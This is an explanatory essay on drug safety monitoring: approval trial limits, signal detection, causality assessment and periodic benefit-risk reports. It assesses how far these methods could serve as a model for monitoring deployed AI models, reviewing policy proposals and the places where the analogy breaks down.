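# Periodic drug safety reporting as a model for monitoring deployed AI models

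## How medicines are monitored after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harms from medicines, mostly after regulators have approved them. In most countries, the law requires drug companies to send the regulator the reports of suspected harm they receive and, at set intervals, a longer report that reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. Regulators search the accumulated reports for unexpected patterns. They can change the terms on which a drug is sold, or withdraw it from sale, many years after approving it.

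Companies that release general-purpose AI models face a comparable problem. They test a model before release, but the public then uses it for purposes and over periods that no test covered. The drug monitoring system developed in response to the same gap between testing and use, which can be quantified in medicine.

### Why approval trials miss harms

Companies run approval trials mainly to find out whether a drug works. They decide how many people to recruit largely by the statistical power needed to show efficacy, and they rarely run a trial for longer than that requires, according to Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*. *Regulation and Prequalification*, by the World Health Organization (WHO), adds that participants are a selected group, so some side effects emerge only when people with other illnesses take the drug,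 or when people take it for years. Trials seldom include pregnant women, children, elderly people or patients on several medicines at once, according to *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*, so they provide little evidence about interactions between drugs. Trials also test the drug under good conditions, whereas in ordinary use patients forget doses, double them, or take the drug for other conditions.

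Medicines are also given to relatively few people before approval. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across all the medicines, the median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The median for ordinary medicines had changed little since 2000–2010, when Duijnhoven and colleagues found it to be 1,708. The overall fall is probably due in large part to the growing share of orphan medicines, which made up about a fifth of approvals in the earlier study and over a third in the later one.

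For drugs meant for long-term use against diseases that are not life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends that at least 1,000 people take the drug, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reason for those figures. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm the six-month figure for only 54% of ordinary long-term medicines, but for another 37% the public assessment documents gave no number, so the real shortfall is smaller than the 54% suggests.

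When none of the n patients in a company's drug trial suffers a given harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harm's risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credited it to the statistician Hanley. If a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for a small p gives np ≈ 3.

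If a harm does not occur in a trial of 3,000 people, its true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A harm with that risk would be absent from one such trial in twenty, and a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would be absent from about three in four. For the median ordinary medicine, tested in 1,787 people, that upper limit on the risk is about 1 in 600, and for the median orphan medicine it is about 1 in 110. If a million people take a drug with an undetected risk of 1 in 1,000, about a thousand of them will suffer the harm.

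A harm so distinctive that one case would reveal it is easier to detect than one that also occurs in people who take no drug, such as a heart attack. For the second kind, a trial has to show an excess of cases. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial would need 23,511 people in each arm to reliably show a doubling of a harm with a background rate of 1 in 1,000, and 117,697 in each arm at a background rate of 1 in 5,000. Their example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that a 2007 analysis linked to a rise of about 43% in the odds of a heart attack. To confirm a rise of that size before approval, the company would have had to enrol some 60,000 people.

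Duijnhoven and colleagues judged that most patients and doctors would not accept the delay that much larger trials would cause, and that studies after approval are better suited to finding harms that are rare or slow to appear. Trial size also does not seem to predict which drugs stay on the market. In Bouwman and colleagues' data, the 42 medicines that later left the market for any reason had been tested in a median of 1,710 people, compared with 947 for those still on sale, a difference that chance could explain.

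Thalidomide persuaded governments to monitor drugs after their release. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, companies sold it in more than 50 countries as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it harmed an estimated 12,000 infants. Some of the harm came after the Australian obstetrician William McBride linked the drug to birth defects in a 1961 letter to *The Lancet*. The reporting systems that followed included the Yellow Card, which British doctors use to report suspected side effects (James Lind Library, *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*), and an international programme that WHO piloted from 1968 (Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, 2018).

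### One suspected reaction, step by step

Suppose a doctor sees a woman with jaundice six weeks after she started a new arthritis drug. The doctor cannot know whether the drug caused it. At this stage the jaundice is an adverse event, meaning any harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The doctor reports it to the national regulator or the drug's maker. This is called a spontaneous report because nobody asked for it, and it is valid if it includes an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. If the report goes to the maker, the company must forward it to the regulator. When the harm is serious and not on the drug's label, the company usually has 15 calendar days or less to send an expedited report.

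Next, someone translates the doctor's words into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). For example, one patient's hammering in the skull and another's dull throb every afternoon would both be coded as "headache". The coding loses detail but makes it possible to count the reports. A shared electronic format then allows companies and agencies in different countries to exchange the reports.

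The coded report enters a national or regional database. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for years collected reports on drugs and biological products in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and moved the FAERS data there, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. AEMS is also much broader than FAERS. In its launch announcement, the FDA described seven older databases, covering products from vaccines to tobacco, that together received about 6 million reports a year, and said it planned to bring them all into AEMS by the end of May 2026. It also promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA still uses the name FAERS for the drug data on its AEMS page, as do studies based on earlier data.

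FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, 2026). EudraVigilance, its European counterpart, received nearly 1.8 million that year (European Medicines Agency, *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*, 2026). It holds 31.2 million reports on about 17.9 million cases, since one case can produce a first report and several follow-ups. National agencies pass their reports on to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which held over 40 million at the end of 2024, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*. A centre in Sweden has handled the WHO programme's operations since 1978, and the participating countries contain about 99% of the world's people, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Safety in numbers*.

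In any of these databases, the report of our patient's jaundice is one of millions. It starts to matter when it forms part of a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to need checking. A few similar, well-documented cases can be enough to form a signal. Software also flags drugs for which a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports, a method called disproportionality analysis.

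Most potential safety signals are never confirmed. In 2025, European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. That year the agency's safety committee, the PRAC, assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which agency staff had validated 33 and national regulators 27. The two counts do not follow the same signals from start to finish, but they suggest that roughly one in 36 of the potential signals reviewed by agency staff reached the committee as a confirmed signal. The FDA publishes its potential signals every quarter and warns that a drug's presence on the list does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm.

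Assessors then judge whether the drug caused the event, a step called causality assessment. For a report of jaundice, they check whether it began after the first dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped the drug and returned if she restarted it, and whether hepatitis, alcohol or another medicine could explain it. Many assessors use the Naranjo scale, which consists of ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more makes the drug's role "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful". The work is slow, partly because few reports name only one drug and one harm. Lopez and colleagues drew 215 reports from FAERS, which contained 1,562 drug-event pairs.

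Some errors remain after careful scoring because they come from the way doctors prescribe. Diabetic patients often receive insulin late in the disease, when their risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives this as an example of confounding by indication, where the reason for the treatment is also the reason for the harm. Case reports cannot separate the drug's effect from the disease's. Duijnhoven and colleagues therefore hold that measuring the risk behind a signal requires a formal study large enough for the question. Regulators also use active surveillance, searching health records for harms instead of waiting for reports.

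If the link between the arthritis drug and liver damage holds up, the regulator has to act. The FDA can require new label wording, a risk-management programme or more data, or it can suspend sales or withdraw the drug. A regulator can also restrict the drug, for example to patients who have monthly liver tests. The choice depends on the drug's benefits as well as its risks, so a rate of liver damage that is unacceptable in an arthritis drug may be tolerable in one that treats a fatal cancer. A regulator can open a benefit-risk re-evaluation at any time to reassess whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and for which patients.

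### What the maker does and what the regulator does

The maker collects most of the safety data and writes most of the reports. It gathers reports from doctors, patients and the medical literature, codes them, submits them by the deadline and looks for signals in its own data. It also prepares the periodic safety report, which covers everything up to a cut-off date called the data lock point. In Europe it must also keep a risk management plan, which sets out the drug's known and possible risks, the gaps in knowledge, and the studies and precautions meant to address them. The regulator must approve this plan and can require additions. For 410 of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues examined, the plan included safety work beyond the routine.

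The regulator runs the database, screens it independently, judges the maker's reports and makes the decision. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) screens the data on centrally approved medicines, while national agencies divide 1,695 other substances among themselves. The European Commission changed the rules in July 2025, and companies no longer have to notify regulators of each validated signal in a separate submission. In December the EMA began automatically notifying everyone who files reports, including companies, whether they are meeting the deadlines.

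A drug maker has a commercial interest in what its own reports conclude. Doctors and patients can partly offset this by reporting problems directly to the regulator, which then has evidence that did not come through the company. Regulators have had less success in getting companies to finish the studies they agreed to do after approval. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite an American review which found that companies often made slow progress, or none, in starting and completing these studies.

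### The terms for AI models

The provider is the company that develops an AI model and makes it available, as a drug's maker does with a medicine. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months as stronger ones appear. A model version is one specific state of a model, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training), its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed ahead of each conversation), and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. If the provider changes any of these, it creates a new version, even if the product name stays the same.

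With a major release, providers usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. When providers deploy a model publicly, outsiders can use it through an app or by connecting their own software to it. Providers can also deploy a model internally, where their own staff and automated systems use it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Internal deployment can begin well before any public release or happen without one.

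After approval, medicines are monitored through scheduled safety reports, signal detection and benefit-risk re-evaluation. It is unclear whether these methods would work for frontier AI models, which change every few weeks and which no regulator approves for a stated use.

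## Arguments for copying the drug system, and where the analogy breaks

The idea of monitoring AI the way regulators monitor medicines started in health care. In 2021 the physician Peter Embi coined "algorithmovigilance" for detecting and preventing harm from algorithms used on patients. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) set out five practices to borrow. Hospitals and developers would keep evaluating a system after approval, on data from other hospitals and later years. Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, could file a case report giving the version, the hardware and the events that led up to the error. All reports would use one vocabulary, as drug regulators use MedDRA. Investigators would look for the cause of each error. Finally, developers would publish the known harms by frequency, using the scale in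 European prescribing information, from "very common" (at least 1 patient in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000).

Balendran and colleagues also want the findings updated regularly, in a report modelled on the periodic safety report. They believe their ideas apply outside health care, but their examples are medical systems. These have a stated purpose and often a regulator's approval, while a general-purpose model has neither.

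### What the proposals for general-purpose models would copy

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with 20 experts and based its proposals on the FDA's rules for the riskiest class of medical devices. It recommended that regulators approve the most capable models before sale. For the period after sale, it recommended an ombudsman to take complaints, disclosure of incidents and near misses (events that could have become serious incidents), and a power to make developers and hosting sites suspend or retire a harmful model.

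*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a new American agency that would license the training and release of the largest models, under a system based mostly on aircraft certification. After release, the agency and the developer would repeat the capability tests from time to time, using the newest techniques for drawing out what a model can do. They would also log harms and near misses, and inspectors would visit the developer's sites. Developers would not have to renew their certificates regularly, because the frontier moves so quickly. The plan therefore has no equivalent of the fixed date by which a drug's maker must reassess its benefits and risks.

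*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends adverse event reporting but does not argue for approval. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The report advises starting with a narrow set of harms, because reporting systems in other fields that asked for too much received so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. It also suggests considering an exemption for developers that test thoroughly before release and publish a summary of the results. That exemption fits poorly with the drug precedent, in which companies must report after approval because trials miss harms.

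*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) uses pharmacovigilance as the last of three layers, after automated tests and attacks on the model by human experts. Williams and Scurrell would compare each user with others of the same age group, because a jump in session length may mean healthy interest in an adult and dependency in a teenager. Regulators would also add up many mild reports, as epidemiologists do, so they could act before a catastrophe.

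Only Balendran and colleagues ask for something close to a periodic safety report. The other proposals mostly copy the reporting system and the powers that go with it.

### What the critics object to

Most critics of an "FDA for AI" are arguing against approval before release. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined that kind of regulation in 2024. According to *Certified Safe*, they argued that the firms to regulate could become so numerous "as to defy manageability". *Certified Safe* responds that few firms can afford to train a frontier model, but it also cites a forecast that weakens this response. In 2024, training a model with the capabilities implied by the American reporting threshold cost more than $150 million, and the forecast has that cost falling to $1 million by 2028. A system that monitored only frontier providers would then miss many developers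 of models as capable as the frontier models of a few years earlier.

Carpenter and Ezell also credit approval with a benefit that reporting lacks. Companies run more tests under approval because a regulator is likely to set a higher bar for release than they would.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, studied the FDA's history for lessons on AI policy and called the popular slogan "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argued that the FDA's methods suit finished applications, because an evaluator can check whether a product does its particular job. For the underlying model, it thought that listing the possible harms in advance may be impossible, and that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. The institute still found much to admire in how the FDA makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist and then analyses that evidence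 itself, and periodic reporting relies on both practices.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary in the newsletter Out of Control, objects on free-speech grounds that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint. Prior restraint is government control of speech before it is expressed, and the US Constitution generally forbids it. The commentary favours voluntary testing, information-sharing and rapid response to concrete threats. Reporting after release avoids most of this objection, though perhaps not all of it. Bommasani and colleagues note that American courts more readily uphold disclosure rules when the information is factual and uncontroversial. A count of incidents would probably meet that test, but the core of a periodic safety report, a company's judgement that its model's benefits outweigh its risks, might not.

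### Where a model is unlike a medicine

A ten-milligram tablet of a drug contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, so assessors can add up reports from dozens of countries. Each report can give the dose, the treatment dates and the batch number. But between two reports of the same harm from a frontier model, its provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt or the filters, and an outside developer may have connected it to a web browser or a database. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. Dose is even harder to define, because counting messages or hours does not measure exposure to a harm that a single sentence can cause.

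Balendran and colleagues would address this by also recording the model version, the hardware, and any other system that influenced the output. That would solve part of the problem, but once investigators sort reports by version, each new version starts with no reports unless someone can show that it is similar enough to the previous one to combine their data.

The second difference is that a model has no approved indication, which for a drug is the medical purpose a regulator allows it to be sold for. In drug terms, all use of a frontier model is off-label. A regulator reassessing an arthritis drug can judge how much liver damage is too much because it knows what the drug is for. The AI Now Institute adds that nobody has settled what would count as efficacy for AI, so evidence of benefits is missing too.

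Breadth of use only partly explains the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that the FDA can regulate general-purpose software for dispensing drugs because people understand how it can hurt patients, and every route to harm begins with distribution, where the agency can step in. There is no agreed account of how general-purpose AI models cause harm or where a regulator could step in.

A provider could weigh benefit against harm separately for each use, such as programming, medical questions and companionship. Usage data would show which uses matter most. Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures showing that use of its Claude models was concentrated on software development and technical writing. The drug system's remedies would still be hard to apply. A drug regulator can tell doctors to stop prescribing a medicine to pregnant women, but a provider that wants to end one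 use of a model has to recognise that use from the conversation, and users can disguise it.

Some harm from AI is deliberate, or falls on people who never used the product. Drug safety also deals with harm to people who did not choose the drug, such as the infants harmed by thalidomide, but a mother's doctor could find out what she had taken. Williams and Scurrell describe a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. A victim like that has used no AI product and usually cannot name the one that produced the video, and a drug report is not valid without a suspect drug. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about employers, police forces and banks, which apply AI systems to people who often do not know it. People who do not know about a system cannot report harm from it, and the organisation using it may prefer not to.

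Misuse also changes in response to monitoring. Liver damage stays the same when a regulator publishes a warning, but a fraudster can move to another model or read incident reports for ideas. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) therefore want governments to coordinate how they share such information. Drug regulators' open databases are a poor template for reporting misuse. Companies are not well prepared for misuse either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

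The last difference is the regulator's power. A drug company reports to an agency that approved its product and can remove it from the market. In most places, an AI provider needs no such approval, even where it has a duty to report, and the AI Now Institute argues that the largest technology firms can treat fines as a routine cost. But the institute also found that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a drug is on sale, and that its record of acting is weaker after that point. The proposals for monitoring AI models therefore borrow from the stage at which the FDA has least control. Doctors and insurers partly make up for this by declining to prescribe a drug or pay for it, but few people have a similar role between an AI provider and its users.

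Legislators could let a regulator suspend models it never approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a power to suspend models, but in addition to approval before sale. Bommasani and colleagues would instead send reports to agencies that already have authority over the harm in question. Either arrangement needs a published standard for when to act. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the American government had no clear standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been off the market for weeks over safety concerns, and OpenAI had reportedly delayed a release at the White House's request. According to Cato, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A company in that position cannot tell which facts in a safety report might get its product suspended, so it has a reason to report as little as possible.

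### Stopping a drug and rerunning a conversation

AI is easier to study in one respect. In a case like that of the patient who developed jaundice on an arthritis drug, assessors look at what happened when she stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and when she took it again (rechallenge).

Stopping a drug and then restarting it is an imperfect test of whether it caused harm. The jaundice might have faded even if the patient had kept taking the drug. Few doctors would knowingly restart a drug that may destroy a patient's liver, and stopping a drug can't reverse a death or a birth defect. Even a clear result compares one patient at two different times, when other things about her have changed too.

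A provider that keeps its logs and old model versions can rerun a conversation from the same point repeatedly. For medical AI, Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducibility tests, which recreate the conditions of an error, and ablation studies, which remove or replace one component at a time. The same approach would work for a chatbot. Suppose a user with kidney disease asks which painkiller to take, and the model recommends one that damages the kidneys. Investigators cut the log off just before the bad reply, give this opening to the same model version many times, and count how often the bad advice recurs. They then test the previous version, followed by versions that differ in a single part, such as the system prompt or a filter. If the bad advice appears in 4% of reruns with the new system prompt and 0.1% with the old one, the new prompt is probably the cause.

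One rerun proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. By the rule of three, a reply that never appears in 300 reruns could still have a true rate of up to 1%. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions with rates of 1% and 2%, investigators need about 2,300 reruns of each. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, they need about 23,500 of each. That is almost exactly the number of patients that Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated for each arm of a drug trial, because the arithmetic is the same. Generating 47,000 replies is far cheaper than recruiting 47,000 patients, but all those replies come from rerunning a single conversation. To learn how often the model gives dangerous advice to people with kidney disease, investigators need many different conversations and a reliable way to grade the answers.

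Comparing model versions on logged conversations works best for a single reply. In a longer exchange, each user message responds to what the original model wrote, so once another version answers differently, the rest of the log no longer follows. Investigators can stop there or continue with a second model playing the user, though that model's messages may differ from what a real person would have written.

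The log may also be incomplete. The original reply may have depended on a stored memory of earlier chats, or on a web page that has since changed. Stein and colleagues describe how an application's developer and the company hosting the model can each hold usage data, and each owes its customers confidentiality. If people download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, the provider may have no log at all.

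Privacy is a harder problem in AI monitoring than in drug safety. Researchers can study a drug's harms in anonymised records, but Balendran and colleagues note that analysing a medical AI system requires access to patients' health records. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate conversations, or anonymising conversations before analysis. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, and anonymising a conversation can remove the detail that prompted the reply, such as an age or a diagnosis.

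Even a perfect rerun shows only that a model version tends to produce a certain reply. Investigators still need ordinary medical causality assessment to determine whether the user took the painkiller and whether it damaged the kidneys. Rerunning is weakest for harms that build up over months, such as the emotional dependency, loss of skills and gradual drift in how far people trust the system that Williams and Scurrell list. Every reply may be harmless in such a case, so investigators have no particular reply to rerun. They would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use the model less. This comparison has the same problem as the insulin and heart attack example, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely. Williams and Scurrell accept that separating AI's effect from everything else in a person's life remains difficult. The nearest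 equivalent of dechallenge would be to ask some users to stop for a few weeks, which is an experiment on people and needs their consent.

### What an analogy cannot settle

People use both medicines and AI models in ways that no test covered. This is a good reason to expect new harms after release, but it is not evidence that drug regulators' methods would find them. The lessons also depend on what an author compares AI to. *Certified Safe* draws on aircraft certification and proposes inspections and a licence without regular renewal, while Bommasani and colleagues, who looked at aviation and cybersecurity reporting as well as medicine, propose a reporting system and no licence.

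A procedure that works in one setting can fail in another, even within the same field. According to Stein and colleagues, transport safety boards that investigate accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and incident reporting in health care works best where standard corrective action follows. A reporting duty copied without the institutions that support it may achieve little. The analogy also does not show that drug safety reporting itself works. Williams and Scurrell, who want independent evaluation of AI, concede that formal audits can become a ritual that produces documents but no assurance.

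## What a periodic drug safety report contains, and what studies say it adds

Drug companies have had to produce periodic safety reports since the 1990s. The reports attract the same complaint as audits. Companies write them about their own products, often running to several hundred pages, and anything urgent in them should already have reached the regulator by a faster route.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules, sets the format. The first version, from 1996, covered only safety. The current version, which took effect in Europe in January 2013, also requires companies to evaluate the drug's benefits, since a risk is hard to judge without them (EMA, *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)*, 2013). ICH renamed the document the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report, but European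 law still calls it a Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR).

### Inside the template

A company normally writes one report for each active substance, covering every approved use, dose and form. The template has 19 numbered parts and a set of appendices, and the company must complete every part, even if only to state that it has nothing to report. Suppose the maker of the arthritis drug in the earlier example is writing its report two years after the first approval and has several cases of jaundice on file.

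The report starts by listing the countries that have approved the drug, with the dates, doses and approved uses. Then it describes the significant actions that the company or any regulator has taken for safety reasons since the last report, such as stopping a trial, suspending sales or writing to doctors. If Japan's regulator has begun to require liver tests, European assessors can learn that from this section. The company must also give the reason for each action. According to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), writing only "interruption of the placing on the market" is not enough, because assessors need to know whether the reason bears on the drug's benefits and risks.

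The company also lists any changes to its reference safety information, usually its own worldwide statement of the drug's known risks. This information is the baseline for the rest of the report. If it already lists liver damage, for example, the company has to show whether new cases are more frequent or more severe than expected. If it doesn't, the cases may indicate a new harm.

The company then estimates how many people have taken the drug, both in trials and in ordinary use. Twenty cases of jaundice among 5,000 patients would call for a different response from twenty among five million. Companies often cannot count patients, so they may count prescriptions, days of treatment or, if they have nothing better, the tonnes they sold. They must explain the method and use it consistently across reports. Where they can, they break the estimate down by age, sex, dose, region and approved use.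 They also describe patterns of use outside the approved terms, such as overdose or the prescription of an epilepsy drug for nerve pain.

The company then tabulates the harms, without commentary. One table counts serious adverse events in its clinical trials, for patients on the drug and for those on a placebo or another treatment. It includes events that nobody blamed on the drug, because comparing rates between the groups is more informative than judging each case. Another table counts the reactions that doctors, patients, regulators and journals have reported since approval, with the number from the latest interval next to the running total. An assessor could see that nine of the 14 cases of jaundice since launch came in the past six months.

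Eight parts then cover the other evidence, including trials, observational studies, animal and laboratory findings, and published papers. Companies should also describe patterns of medication error, including near misses. One part covers trials in which a drug for a serious illness failed to work, since an ineffective drug can harm patients by taking the place of an effective one. Another covers important information that arrives while the company is writing the report.

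Part 15 is a table of signals. For each signal, the company gives the date it became aware of it, the source, the main evidence, what it has done or plans to do, and whether the evaluation is finished. A single convincing case can count as a signal, but a high score in a disproportionality analysis counts only after someone at the company has checked it and decided to investigate further.

The company justifies its conclusions in part 16. It can refute a signal, classify the harm as a potential risk, meaning there is reason to suspect the drug but too little evidence to conclude that it caused the harm, or accept the harm as an identified risk. For the arthritis drug, it would argue from the timing of the cases, what happened when patients stopped treatment, and the trial data. It cannot dismiss a case only because the reporting doctor thought the drug was not responsible. If the company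 accepts liver damage as an identified risk, it has to describe how often the damage occurs and how uncertain that figure is, which patients it affects, whether it heals, and whether a blood test would catch it early. It also has to assess whether existing precautions are working.

Part 17 covers the evidence of benefit. In part 18, the company weighs the benefits against the risks for each approved use and, where the balance differs, for each group of patients. It names the most important benefits and risks, considers how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist, and explains its reasoning. It may calculate a score, but the guideline does not require one. In the last part, it states its conclusions and proposes any action, such as a new warning.

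This evaluation is narrower than the template suggests. European regulators assume that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks at the start of the interval, and the EMA does not want companies to rework the original evidence of efficacy when the only new data are about safety. New evidence that the drug does not work requires a detailed analysis. Regulators also do not rely on the report to find new harms. ICH did not design it for that purpose, and under its guideline a company should not use the report to announce important new safety information for the first time. If the arthritis drug's maker learned of three deaths from liver failure, it would have to report them through the faster channels.

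### Lock points and lengthening intervals

Every report covers data up to its data lock point, called the coverage date in AI risk reports. ICH ties the lock point to the date of the drug's first approval anywhere in the world, so that regulators in different regions can review the same data. After the lock point, the company has 70 calendar days to submit a report that covers up to a year, and 90 days for one that covers a longer period.

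Before 2012, European companies reported every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, according to *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024). In the United States, section 314.80 of the FDA's regulations requires companies to report every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. The FDA issued *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016) for companies that use the international format.

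The EU now treats the old scheme as a default. Since 2012, a binding list has set the interval for each active substance. EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that the agency updates the list every month and that changes normally take effect six months later. A regulator can also ask for an extra report at any time. Regulators set shorter intervals for new products, for products that reach new groups of patients, and when they see signs of misuse or know little about a product's safety. Most generic medicines do not need periodic reports unless the list or their own approval requires them.

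In 2012, regulators gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries on the original list a 13-year reporting interval that ended in 2025. Most were long-established substances with no pressing safety problem. As of February 2022, reports on 1,188 of them were still due in 2025, in addition to the roughly 868 reports that Europe's regulators expected in a typical year.

Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues, most of them EMA staff, built a statistical model to spread out the work. They asked national regulators how often the makers of 45 sample substances should report, then modelled the answers using data such as the substance's age, the number of recent case reports and the number of recent signals that had led to action. Age had the most influence, and one signal that led to action shortened the predicted interval by about five months. For 77% of the deferred substances, the model gave an interval of nine to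 ten years. These intervals raise the share of all listed substances with reporting intervals of at least seven years from 17% to 46%. The EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, endorsed the plan in 2022.

The model reproduces regulators' opinions about how often to assess a drug. It contains no evidence on whether more frequent reports uncover more harm, so it cannot show that ten years is a safe interval. Regulators' capacity also shaped the result. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues calculated that at 868 assessments a year, some substances would still be waiting in 2100. The plan therefore raises the target to 1,000 a year, which would allow the deferred substances to be assessed by 2038.

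### One assessment for every maker

Several companies often sell the same active substance. If at least two EU countries have approved products containing it, regulators assess all the companies' reports together. Suppose five companies sell the arthritis drug and each has three cases of liver failure. Each company might see no pattern in its own three cases, but the assessor can examine all fifteen.

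A member of the PRAC leads the assessment, or a lead country does if only national agencies have approved the products. The lead assessor has 60 days to write a preliminary report. The companies and the other PRAC members can comment until day 90, and the PRAC adopts its recommendation by day 120. It can recommend leaving the approvals as they are, changing their terms, suspending them or revoking them. If it recommends any change, a second committee gives its view by day 134. If the European Commission has to decide, it takes up to 67 more days.

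The outcome binds every company concerned, even those whose medicines are exempt from routine reporting, according to *PSURs (Periodic safety update reports)*, a guide from the Italian medicines agency, AIFA. When the PRAC asks for a new warning, it normally writes one wording for all the makers, so that patients get the same advice whichever brand they take.

Suppose a patient develops jaundice the day after a lock point and the next one is six months away. After that second lock point, the company has 70 days to submit its report, the assessment takes up to 134 days, and the Commission's decision takes up to 67. A warning that depended on this route alone could come about 15 months after the case.

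Rule changes in 2025 and 2026 added duties and cut some reporting. The regulation the Commission adopted in July 2025 requires companies to monitor EudraVigilance and use it alongside their own data. The EMA expects them to include their findings in their periodic reports. The regulation also requires each report to give the results of any checks on whether precautions work. Because companies no longer notify regulators of each validated signal separately, the signal table in the periodic report now matters more.

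In its explanatory note, revised in April 2026, the EMA discourages assessors from asking for lists of individual cases and tells them to consider whether a further review is likely to be useful before they request one. Once the PRAC agrees that a company has refuted a signal, the company should in principle not have to keep following it up as a precaution. The EMA plans to include these points in a full revision of its guidance on periodic reports.

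### What the reports have yielded

In *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management of biopharmaceuticals*, Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2012) studied what happened after companies submitted reports on biological medicines, such as antibodies and hormones made with biotechnology. They used the Dutch regulator's confidential files to examine the first report submitted on each of 70 products between July 2008 and June 2010. The median report was 396 pages long, or 69 without the appendices that list individual cases, and the longest was 30,901 pages. The median assessment by regulators was 17 pages long.

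| What followed from the assessment | Reports, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Change to the label | 27 (39%) |
| New potential safety concern | 23 (33%) |
| Continued monitoring of an earlier concern | 55 (79%) |
| Missing information, poor presentation or quality problems to correct | 46 (66%) |
| No follow-up at all | 5 (7%) |
| Finding that the overall benefit-risk balance had changed | 0 |

The last row leaves out two products that regulators had already suspended. The paper's abstract gives 26 label changes instead of 27, which does not change the overall findings.

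Label changes followed 3 of 20 reports on products more than ten years past their first approval, compared with 23 of 50 reports on newer ones. They were also more common for cancer and immune-system drugs (58%) than for other drugs (25%). Both results support the EU's decision to set reporting intervals by risk, though the groups are small.

Few of the new concerns led to a label change, at least in the short run. Ebbers and colleagues could compare two successive reports for 45 products. The first reports had raised 106 new potential concerns, and regulators or companies had decided either to review all the data on them or to watch them closely. By the next report, seven had led to a label change, 55 had led to more follow-up, and 31 needed no more. The researchers could find no further mention of 11. The study missed any label changes made after the second report. It also suggests that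 most label changes came from harms that were already well documented when the company wrote its report, and few from requests to keep looking.

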